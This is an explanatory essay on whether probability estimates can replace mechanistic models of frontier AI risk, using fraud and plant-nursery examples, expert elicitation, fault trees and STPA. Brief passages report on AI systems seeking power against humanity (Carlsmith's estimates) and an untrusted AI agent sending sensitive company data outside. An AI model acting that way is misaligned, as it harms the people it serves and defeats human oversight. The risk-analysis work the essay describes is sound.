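# Whether likelihood-based estimates can substitute for mechanistic models of AI risk

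## Two ways to model how AI could cause harm

A risk model is a structured account of how a source of danger could lead to harm. Engineers have used such models since the 1970s to judge the safety of nuclear reactors, and researchers are now trying to build them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The harms include AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons development, and the loss of human control over an AI system.

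In a likelihood-based model of AI harm, analysts assign probabilities to uncertain quantities, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, and compute how often to expect harm of a given size. In a mechanistic model, they instead trace step by step how a danger turns into harm and what would block it. Likelihood-based models are also called "probabilistic" or "stochastic", and a mechanistic model that always gives the same outcome for the same conditions is called "deterministic".

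Both kinds of model are hard to build for AI, because nobody fully understands how these systems behave and there are few past disasters to learn from. Probabilities are tempting because an expert can estimate one without knowing the mechanism. Whether that estimate can substitute for a mechanistic model depends on how people want to use it.

### Risk as scenarios, probabilities and consequences

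The definition that most risk analysts start from is more than forty years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

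R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. This produces a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick treated the whole curve as the risk, rather than its average. They called the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence".

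Ten frauds a year at $50,000 each cost $500,000 a year on average. A 1% yearly chance of a single $50 million fraud has the same average cost, but many companies would not survive that fraud. Defining risk as likelihood multiplied by severity is still common. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives this as an often-used definition, with euros per year as the unit, before turning to Kaplan and Garrick's more general one. In AI, *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and monitoring risk continually, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period. Averages are convenient for budgets and comparisons, but they hide the rare catastrophes that most work on frontier AI risk is about.

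Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on whether one goes by rowboat or ocean liner. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A system's score on a capability test describes a hazard, so it can be an input to a risk model but not its output. The damage from an AI system that writes excellent phishing emails depends on who uses it, whom they target and what defences the targets have.

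### Realistic profiles and pessimistic tests

Much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from two established ways of analysing safety in older industries. One is probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers try to list every credible accident sequence. A complex plant can have thousands. They use past incidents, component tests and expert judgment to estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and try to neither overstate nor understate the danger. The result is a risk profile, such as the annual probability of a core meltdown or a curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick described.

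Deterministic safety analysis starts from a short list of severe accidents chosen in advance, called design-basis accidents. Engineers assume unfavorable conditions and check whether the system still meets fixed pass-or-fail criteria. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a reactor that suddenly loses its coolant. The analysts assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same moment, and they must show that the emergency cooling still prevents core damage. They do not ask how probable the loss of coolant is.

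The pessimism is deliberate, because a plant that survives the worst case on the list should cope with milder ones. But passing gives little evidence about how the plant would handle accidents of a different kind. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, equipment failures and human errors compounded one another. According to Touzet and colleagues, traditional deterministic analysis had struggled to predict this pattern. A probabilistic profile is also not enough on its own, since somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable before using it to make a decision. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, combine the two methods.

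### Three senses of "mechanistic"

In AI, people use "mechanistic" in at least three senses, so equating mechanistic models with deterministic safety analysis is too simple. An argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

One way to model how AI could cause harm is to trace a causal pathway through the world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches such a pathway for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. AI reduces the skill and time each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. The pathway covers only events outside the AI model, so an analyst can map it without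 knowing how the model works internally.

The pass/fail test against a chosen accident differs from a mechanistic model. It can rest on physical laws, as when an engineer calculates the temperature of reactor fuel, but it can also rest on a stress test, which a system may pass without anyone being able to explain why.

Another kind of account describes which processes inside an AI model produce its behaviour, and what those processes would do in untested conditions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, are seeking this kind of account but do not yet have one for whole systems. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit an enormous number of free variables to data rather than assembling a model from parts they designed, so they have no blueprint of the resulting logic.

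Only the causal pathway combines easily with probabilities, because a modeller can assign each step a chance of success. Kaplan and Garrick's triplet begins with a scenario, and Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building and risk estimation together. A single model can therefore be both mechanistic and likelihood-based.

Some risk estimates, unlike mechanistic models, have no causal pathway behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a company that used a scoring table to rate each harm for likelihood, severity and observability. It credited the company with having a structured method, but judged the method too high-level to count as risk modelling and asked for distinct threat scenarios with step-by-step causal pathways to inform the scores. The company scored 25% on this criterion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose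 AI calls for risk modelling, but Ziosi and colleagues note that it accepts a risk estimate given as a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

### A fraud worked both ways

A small invented case shows what each approach delivers. Criminals use an AI voice clone to impersonate a company's finance director and ask staff for an urgent transfer. They make 1,000 attempts a year across some group of companies. An attempt has to get through three steps:

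- the call reaches an employee who can make payments (chance 0.10);
- that employee believes the voice (chance 0.20, given that the call got through);
- the payment goes out before anyone stops it (chance 0.50, given that the employee believed the voice).

Each success costs the victim $50,000. The likelihood-based calculation takes two lines:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10 successes a year

10 × $50,000 = $500,000 a year

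The same figures can look alarming or harmless depending on how the analyst defines the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) raises this problem about the Act's definition of risk. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or above 99.99%. A regulator can learn very little from a probability without a stated unit, such as per attempt or per year.

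In the mechanistic version, the analyst sets the numbers aside and examines the chain of events. Every route ends with an employee releasing a payment. Suppose each company adopts a rule that no payment leaves until a second employee has called the finance director back on a number already on file. That call reaches the real director, not the voice clone. If the check is reliable, the fraud fails every time, whether the first two chances are 0.10 and 0.20 or both equal 1. The analyst can reach this conclusion without estimating how good criminals are at reaching and fooling employees.

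That is a strong result from little information, but it depends on the call-back being reliable. If staff skip it one time in twenty, expected losses with the original chances fall from $500,000 to $25,000 a year. But if better voice clones push the first two chances up to 1, the loss is 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.05 × $50,000, or $1.25 million, which is more than before the check was introduced. So when the call-back is sometimes skipped, the analyst can no longer ignore the other probabilities. The analyst also can't tell from the chain alone how many attempts to expect, or whether the losses prevented justify the staff time.

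### What the $500,000 leaves open

The likelihood-based answer has gaps as well, and they come from different kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies.

Some of the uncertainty is due to chance. Even if all the inputs are exactly right and the attempts are independent, the number of successful frauds will vary from year to year, falling between 7 and 13 in roughly three years out of four. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, and studying the fraud further will not remove it.

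Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the 0.20 probability that an employee believes a cloned voice may be a guess. If the true figure is 0.05, the expected loss is $125,000 a year, and if it is 0.60, the loss is $1.5 million. An experiment with real employees could narrow that range. Epistemic uncertainty is large in AI. Touzet and colleagues trace it to the shortage of historical data, large gaps in risk analysis, outside researchers' limited access to AI models, and the opacity of the models.

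Kaplan and Garrick distinguished the two without using either name. They used "frequency" for how often an outcome would occur if someone could repeat the same course of action many times, and "probability" for a person's state of knowledge about that frequency. Under their fuller definition, an analyst therefore presents a family of risk curves instead of one. She can say, for example, that she is 90% confident that losses above a given size occur no more often than a given rate. If she merges the curves into one, readers can no longer tell how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from ignorance.

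Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps and links belong in the model. It is also a lack of knowledge, but better estimates of the existing quantities do not reduce it. Suppose the criminals stop ringing employees and instead break into the company's records to replace a supplier's bank details with their own. The next routine payment to that supplier then goes to the criminals, with no urgent request or cloned voice. Changing the values 0.10, 0.20 or 0.50 would not add this route to the model. The call-back rule may also fail to stop the payment, because the finance director will truthfully confirm that the company owes the supplier money. Touzet and colleagues make a similar distinction between estimation error, which typically shrinks as data accumulate, and approximation error, which comes from the model's simplified picture of the world and remains however much data one collects.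 Structural mistakes therefore affect both kinds of model. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add a category for "other" scenarios and assign it a probability.

### What "substitute" could mean

People who ask whether likelihood estimates can replace mechanistic models may have any of three purposes in mind, and in the fraud case the answer is different for each.

The estimate cannot explain the harm. A company group that counted ten successes in last year's 1,000 attempts would reach the same $500,000 without knowing any of the steps involved. Any three probabilities that multiply to 0.01 would also give that figure.

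Choosing safeguards is less clear-cut. Halving the first chance, from 0.10 to 0.05, reduces the overall risk as much as halving the third, from 0.50 to 0.25, so the multiplication gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on which step a safeguard acts on and how far it can lower the chance of that step, which the analyst learns by studying the mechanism. Probabilities then help the analyst compare a cheap safeguard that halves a chance with an expensive one that nearly eliminates it.

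The case for substituting likelihood-based estimates for mechanistic models is strongest when someone has to decide whether to release an AI system. The decision-maker needs to know whether the remaining harm is below some limit, and a trustworthy total would be enough to decide this even if its derivation were unclear. The difficulty is producing a total that can be trusted. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes one cautious approach, which is to overestimate the risk on purpose by using the upper end of the plausible range. In the fraud case, that means judging the voice clone by $1.5 million instead of $500,000. This guards against a wrong input, but not against a route to harm that the estimate leaves out.

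*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of these questions. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise analysts for estimating likelihoods and modelling mechanisms separately. Some analysts put numbers on whatever they happen to have data for, while others write scenarios without probabilities. In their view, analysts need scenarios to form a coherent picture of the risk and estimates to set a defensible limit on it.

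To tell whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold, they want a model that is clear around that threshold. To find the most effective safeguards, they want one that captures the causal pathways accurately, and they warn that using a single model for both purposes may distort the answers. They report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need several models. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for choosing safeguards. They also think building a model is useful even before it contains any numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and the bottlenecks in an attack.

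The paper synthesizes expert discussion and literature to clarify open questions, not to resolve them. The two proposals it compares in detail both attach probabilities to a causal structure. One follows individual attack scenarios step by step, and the other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their probabilistic dependencies. Several of the paper's authors helped write one of these proposals. The paper discusses a purely deterministic test and a bare estimate without scenarios mainly as background, so the comparison cannot show how well either would perform against an approach that combines probabilities with a causal structure.

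The experts at the workshop doubted that anyone can model more than some of the possible scenarios for frontier AI, and they thought that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still help to rank safeguards or identify the dominant pathways, but it cannot show that total harm stays under a limit, which matters for release decisions.

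## The case for estimating likelihoods first

A company usually has to decide whether to release an AI model, and with which safeguards, before anyone has traced every route to harm. People who favor starting with likelihood estimates think a rough probability, given with its uncertainty, is more useful for that decision than an unfinished account of the mechanism. They also think specialists can supply the probability much sooner.

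### Probability as a degree of belief

In *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems*, a 1990 article in *Science*, the reactor safety specialist George Apostolakis argued that a probability in a safety assessment measures someone's degree of belief, given what that person knows. This was his answer to the obvious objection that a probability for an unprecedented event has no basis. The objection applies if a probability is the share of past cases in which something happened. Nuclear engineers faced this difficulty decades ago, because severe reactor accidents were too rare for them to estimate a probability from past cases.

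A bet makes the definition exact. If an analyst puts the chance that an employee believes a cloned voice at 0.20, as in the fraud example, she means that she would be equally happy to bet on the employee believing the voice or, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. She can make that comparison without any theory of why people trust voices. If she knows little, she can still answer, but she should be quicker to change her answer when evidence arrives.

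On this account, degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence as those rules prescribe. A person can meet both conditions and still be badly wrong, so the definition establishes that the estimate is meaningful but not that it is accurate. Apostolakis also retained mechanisms. In his scheme, the analyst has a model of the system, and her degrees of belief concern the model's parameters and assumptions.

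### What the numbers are for

Numbers let us compare different dangers on a common scale, and even rough categories help. Touzet and colleagues describe the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks by plotting bands of likelihood against bands of impact.

Estimates also show which uncertainties are most worth researching. In the fraud example, the expected loss ranges from $125,000 to $1.5 million a year, depending on how likely employees are to believe the voice. If it ranged only from $450,000 to $550,000 depending on how often callers get through, the companies should first test whether employees believe the voice.

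Halstead and Righetti (2026) publish numerical estimates in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, though they concede that figures can convey more confidence than they deserve. They do so because the main alternative, qualitative judgment, is also open to bias and makes it harder to see why two people disagree. They think an estimate of the right order of magnitude can guide a decision even when it is imprecise. They recommend using numbers alongside qualitative judgment and would not rely on either alone.

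People who decide without estimating likelihoods still make assumptions about them. Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year and would halve a company's losses from voice-clone fraud. If the company turns it down to save money, it is acting as though it expects to lose less than $200,000 a year to such fraud without the safeguard. Writing that estimate down lets colleagues challenge it.

This argument is weaker against people who follow a fixed rule, such as engineers who test a reactor against a chosen accident. Still, somebody had to decide which accidents were credible enough to test, and that is partly a judgment about likelihood.

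### Six levels of treating uncertainty

An estimate can be more or less complete. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, distinguished six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in her 1996 paper *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*. The table below applies them to the fraud example, where the analyst is unsure how often employees believe the voice. The analyst gives a 40% weight to 0.05, 45% to 0.20 and 15% to 0.60, for a weighted average of 0.20.

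| Level | What the analyst gives | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, without numbers | Criminals can use cloned voices to obtain payments |
| 1 | The worst case | All 1,000 attempts succeed, at a cost of $50 million a year |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Employees believe the voice 60% of the time, and the expected loss is $1.5 million |
| 3 | A best estimate | The expected loss is $500,000 |
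| 4 | One risk curve | A chance for each size of loss, such as 15% for more than $1 million in a year |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | A curve for each possible value: the chance of losing more than $1 million is under 1% if the value is 0.05 or 0.20, and over 95% if it is 0.60 |

Identifying a hazard is enough to justify a remedy that is cheap and clearly worthwhile. Worst cases are hard to use because someone can nearly always imagine a worse one. Plausible upper bounds are more realistic, but they don't allow fair comparisons between risks because one bound may be far more pessimistic than another. Best estimates allow such comparisons but hide rare disasters.

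Level 5 corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves. In this example, it shows that nearly all of the 15% at level 4 comes from uncertainty about how convincing the voice is, and very little from chance.

### How experts arrive at a number, and change it

Where data are missing, experts estimate weights like these. In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends every expert the same question, and each answers alone. The facilitator then circulates the answers and their reasons anonymously, so that nobody defers to an eminent colleague. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats, often until the group roughly agrees.

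The IDEA protocol modifies this procedure. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate, usually a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and a stated confidence that the truth lies within the range.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them. They do not have to agree. The purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test the reasoning.
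3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, for instance by averaging them.

Suppose four experts put the chance that an employee believes the voice at 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. In the discussion, they learn that the fourth was imagining staff who had never heard of voice cloning. They then give second estimates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, which average 0.20.

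Estimating the parameters takes experts a lot of work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of parameters, each of which needs an estimate for each of five levels of AI capability. With twenty parameters, every expert would answer 100 questions in each of two rounds. The researchers therefore had their experts complete the rounds in their own time, over a longer period.

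The analyst uses Bayes' theorem to update the estimate with new evidence. In the fraud example, suppose a company stages the call with ten of its employees, and four believe the voice. For each possible value, the analyst calculates how probable that result would be, multiplies that probability by the value's old weight, and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Possible value | Old weight | Chance of 4 in 10 | New weight |
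|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 45% | 8.8% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 15% | 11.1% | 29% |

The test nearly rules out 0.05 but leaves the other two values plausible, so the average rises from 0.20 to about 0.32 and the expected loss from $500,000 to roughly $800,000 a year. The analyst can make this update without knowing why those four employees believed the voice.

### From capability tests to estimates of harm

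AI developers publish many test scores but very few estimates of what those scores mean outside the tests. Three studies have used expert judgment to make such estimates.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how much access to an AI model would raise the chance of success at one step in a cyberattack on a large company. At this step, a criminal group that has completed the earlier ones develops and deploys malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

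They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team needed for each. They chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the AI model could solve. The experts met online for two hours, in two groups, and followed the IDEA protocol. For each puzzle, the experts had 7.5 minutes to make a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2.5 minutes to revise it.

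The experts estimated the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group gave final estimates between 55% and 60%, while two in the other gave 33%. The higher group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The lower group thought that solving isolated puzzles was weak evidence of skill at real malware development, which involves many connected problems.

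Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misread a question. The percentages are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as measurements. The experts' disagreement is more informative, because they had the same baseline and the same puzzles but differed over what success at puzzles means for real attacks. More puzzles would not settle that. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which are experiments that compare what people achieve with and without an AI system. The disagreement might have stayed hidden if all the experts had talked in one group, since each group drifted towards a shared rationale.

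Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, went all the way from a test result to expected deaths. He studied one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group causes an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with various levels of scientific training;
- the share of them with the technical ability;
- the share whom the authorities or other safeguards would stop;
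- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti drew his evidence from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. He then assumed that future trials show AI giving the laboratory ability to a further 10% of science and engineering graduates, and that expert judges find it also helps with planning. In that case, without further safeguards, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range around the higher figure of 1,200 to 305,000.

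Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed Righetti's analysis and supplied their own values. Their median estimates went from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. Because they were reviewing his analysis, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Righetti also notes that two earlier analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

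In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. A total alone would hide the reason, but the breakdown shows that most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely than trained specialists to attempt an attack. The result therefore depends heavily on a judgment about people's intentions, which testing an AI model cannot provide.

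Halstead and Righetti's subject is computer worms, malware that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. They concentrate on worms that lock or destroy data. By their estimate, WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Their model has five classes of attacker. For each class i, the yearly chance of a major attack, pᵢ, is the chance that the class is capable of one multiplied by the chance that at least one member is willing. The chance that at least one class attacks is then:

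1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected yearly loss from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti leave out later worms because the first might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and they found those effects hard to model.

They estimated the inputs themselves and surveyed 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts in mid-2025. A second round, around the new year, included only four experts. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build a rare, powerful kind of software exploit. The model's estimate of expected damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in the second world.

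The survey ended before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a sharp improvement in writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti have not tested it in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet their condition. This shows a practical advantage of conditional estimates, which analysts can prepare before a capability exists and without knowing when it will arrive.

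### Asking for the total or for each step

In the same survey, Halstead and Righetti also asked directly for the total risk. They asked for the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Given the AI capability, the experts' median rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the superforecasters' median tripled to 15%. They also asked for the expected damage from all such worms that year, which rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

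The dollar estimates are inconsistent. From the answers about a $10 billion attack, Halstead and Righetti inferred a baseline loss from the first major worm of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters. The totals that the two groups gave directly were six to ten times as high. Those totals also cover smaller and later attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest worms to do most of the damage, and they call the baseline totals implausible. The estimates of AI's effect are much more consistent. On both questions, both groups estimated that the assumed capability would multiply the risk by roughly three to five.

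Asking experts directly for a likelihood takes little effort and lets them consider routes that the modeller left out. Asking step by step reveals their reasoning and shows which parameter they disagree about. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking up a question sometimes improves accuracy, but also that simple models often match or beat complex ones when data are sparse. Extra parameters can introduce correlated errors and require the analyst to make more choices that outsiders find hard to check.

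An expert asked to estimate the total existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, has to recall the possible routes to disaster unaided, weigh them, and allow for how governments and companies would respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked AI researchers for such totals. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that humans fail to control advanced AI. The first event includes the second, so the second cannot be more probable. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the wording affects which routes to disaster come to mind.

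Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the question into six. His estimates, for the period to 2070, were:

- AI systems that can plan and act strategically become feasible and affordable (65%);
- people have strong reasons to build them (80%);
- versions that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive (40%);
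- some flawed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%);
- the problem grows until humanity has lost power for good (40%);
- that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that everything before it on the list has happened. Multiplied together, the percentages give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

The conditions make the separate questions harder than they look. To estimate the chance of trillion-dollar damage, an expert has to imagine all the worlds in which the three earlier statements are true. In some of them, well-behaved AI systems already help with defence. In others, smaller incidents have led governments to act, or trouble comes without warning. Her estimate has to average over these worlds, weighted by how likely each one is. A slight tendency to answer high or low also compounds across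 the six questions. An expert who answers 80% to each gets 26% overall, while one who answers 60% gets 5%. The result is also only the probability of catastrophe by this route, not by every route.

Asking experts for both a direct total and an estimate of each step provides a check on the model. If they accept the estimate for every step but reject the product, they probably disagree with how the modeller has structured the steps. Halstead and Righetti treat a systematic gap between direct totals and model results as a possible sign of this. Their direct questions still relied on an understanding of the mechanism. Respondents first received a 16-page briefing on how such worms arise, and Halstead and Righetti had identified the rare exploit as the main bottleneck by studying past attacks.

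## The case for tracing mechanisms first

As the fraud example showed, choosing a safeguard requires knowing which step it acts on. People who favor tracing mechanisms therefore conclude that analysts should work out the steps that lead to a harm before estimating how likely it is.

In an invented, low-stakes case, a plant nursery uses an AI system to water a bench of seedlings at weekends, when nobody is there. The system reads a moisture sensor in one of the pots and decides when to run the pump. An alarm uses the same sensor and messages the gardener if the soil gets too dry. A consultant tells the owner that she has a 0.5% chance of losing the seedlings on any given weekend. She could buy a better pump, buy a second sensor or pay someone to be on call, but the 0.5% estimate doesn't help her choose between them.

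Causal claims are also easier to check than the probability of a rare event. To find out whether a faulty sensor would silence the alarm, the owner can put the sensor in a wet sponge and let the soil dry out. To be 95% confident that the chance of a loss is no higher than 0.5%, she would need about 600 weekends in a row without a loss, or more than eleven years. For an accident with a claimed probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the same confidence requires about 30,000 accident-free years. Many identical facilities could accumulate those years together, but developers replace AI models too quickly to build up records that long.

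### Working backwards and forwards

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backwards. She asks what would be enough to cause it, then asks the same about each cause, until she reaches events she can examine directly. Causes are joined by an AND gate if all of them must occur, and by an OR gate if any one is enough.

In the nursery, the seedlings dry out if the watering stops AND the alarm fails to bring the gardener. The watering stops if the sensor sticks and reads "wet" (S), OR the AI system misjudges a correct reading (M), OR the pump jams (P). The alarm fails if the sensor sticks (S) OR the gardener misses the message (G). With a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND, the tree becomes:

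(S + M + P) × (S + G)

Multiplying this out gives six combinations, but most are redundant. A stuck sensor is enough by itself, so the analyst can drop every longer combination that includes it. This leaves:

S + (M × G) + (P × G)

These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. A stuck sensor defeats both of the nursery's apparent layers of protection, and the owner can learn this without estimating any probabilities.

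An analyst who estimates each layer separately could miss a stuck sensor that disables both. Suppose each layer fails on 1% of weekends, and the stuck sensor causes half of those failures. If the analyst treats the layers as independent, she multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gets a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail on the same weekend. The true chance is about 1 in 200, fifty times higher.

An event tree works forwards from a first event. Suppose the pump jams on Saturday morning:

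| Does the alarm send a message? | When does the gardener come? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Saturday | All the seedlings survive |
| Yes | Sunday | Half of them die |
| No | Monday, when work starts | All of them die |

The fault tree records only whether the gardener missed the message. The event tree adds timing, and shows that a gardener who reads the message but comes a day late still loses half the seedlings. Both trees can include probabilities and can omit a route the analyst did not think of.

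### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, thinks engineers rely too heavily on explaining accidents as chains of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she accepts that this approach works well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems, but argues that the systems people now build are stretching it to its limits.

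The nursery can lose its seedlings even if none of the failures in the fault tree occurs. On Friday evening the gardener waters a few pots by hand, including the one with the sensor. The sensor reports wet soil, so the AI system leaves the pump off and the alarm stays silent. Every part works correctly, but the rest of the bench dries out. An analyst could add this sequence to the tree once she had thought of it, but listing parts that might break would not lead her to it.

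Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software took it for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each behaved as their designers had specified.

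Her criticism of probabilistic analysis follows from this. Engineers have failure rates for valves and pumps, but not for mistaken requirements or bad management, so their estimates tend to cover only the hardware. When toxic gas escaped from the Bhopal pesticide plant in India in 1984, several protective systems were out of action. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made this look extremely unlikely, but poor maintenance and cost-cutting had weakened all of them.

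A probabilistic analyst can include a common cause like this once someone has identified it. Leveson's objection therefore applies more strongly to estimates that only add up component failures than to models that also represent the organization.

### From losses to unsafe commands

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for ways in which the people and machines in charge of a process could fail to keep it within safe limits. The method has four stages, which the nursery can follow like this:

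1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is dead seedlings. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, rather than a source of danger in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. Here the hazards are soil that is too dry or too wet on any part of the bench. Each hazard implies a constraint, such as keeping the whole bench moist.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who controls what, and what information comes back. The gardener sets a moisture target for the AI system, which switches the pump on and off. The sensor reports to the AI system, and the alarm reports to the gardener.
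3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could cause a hazard. The AI system might not run the pump when the bench is dry. It might run the pump when the soil is already soaked. It might start too late, after a hot afternoon, or stop too soon, before water reaches the far end.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. The AI system might leave the pump off because its design assumes that one pot represents the whole bench, and watering by hand makes that assumption false.

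The fourth stage leads to the accident that the fault tree missed. It also suggests putting sensors in several pots as a remedy. A more reliable pump or a better single sensor would not help.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies STPA to a company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. He concentrates on one of 18 listed hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He maps the people, software and AI models around the agent and traces four unsafe control actions back to their possible causes.

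In one of his scenarios, the responsible team detects a problem but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants its research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. In another, a safety function contains a software bug, and nothing checks whether the function worked. Testing the AI model alone would reveal neither problem. The analysis can also guide such tests, because it identifies safeguards that work only if the AI system lacks a particular ability.

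Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He found causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. However, the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and he did not have a second team analyze the same system by another method. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. His results show that STPA can produce useful questions about frontier AI, but not that it finds more than other methods would.

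The method may not take much work. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. By contrast, he finds that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

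### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Cybersecurity specialists divide attacks into stages, from researching a target to stealing or damaging its data. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use these stages to ask where AI would help attackers most. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, chose seven common types of attack using records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data.

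They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used detailed timelines of past attacks and asked experts to compare how demanding different stages were in historical cases. They worry that AI could make the most demanding stages easier, so that more people can carry out a sophisticated attack.

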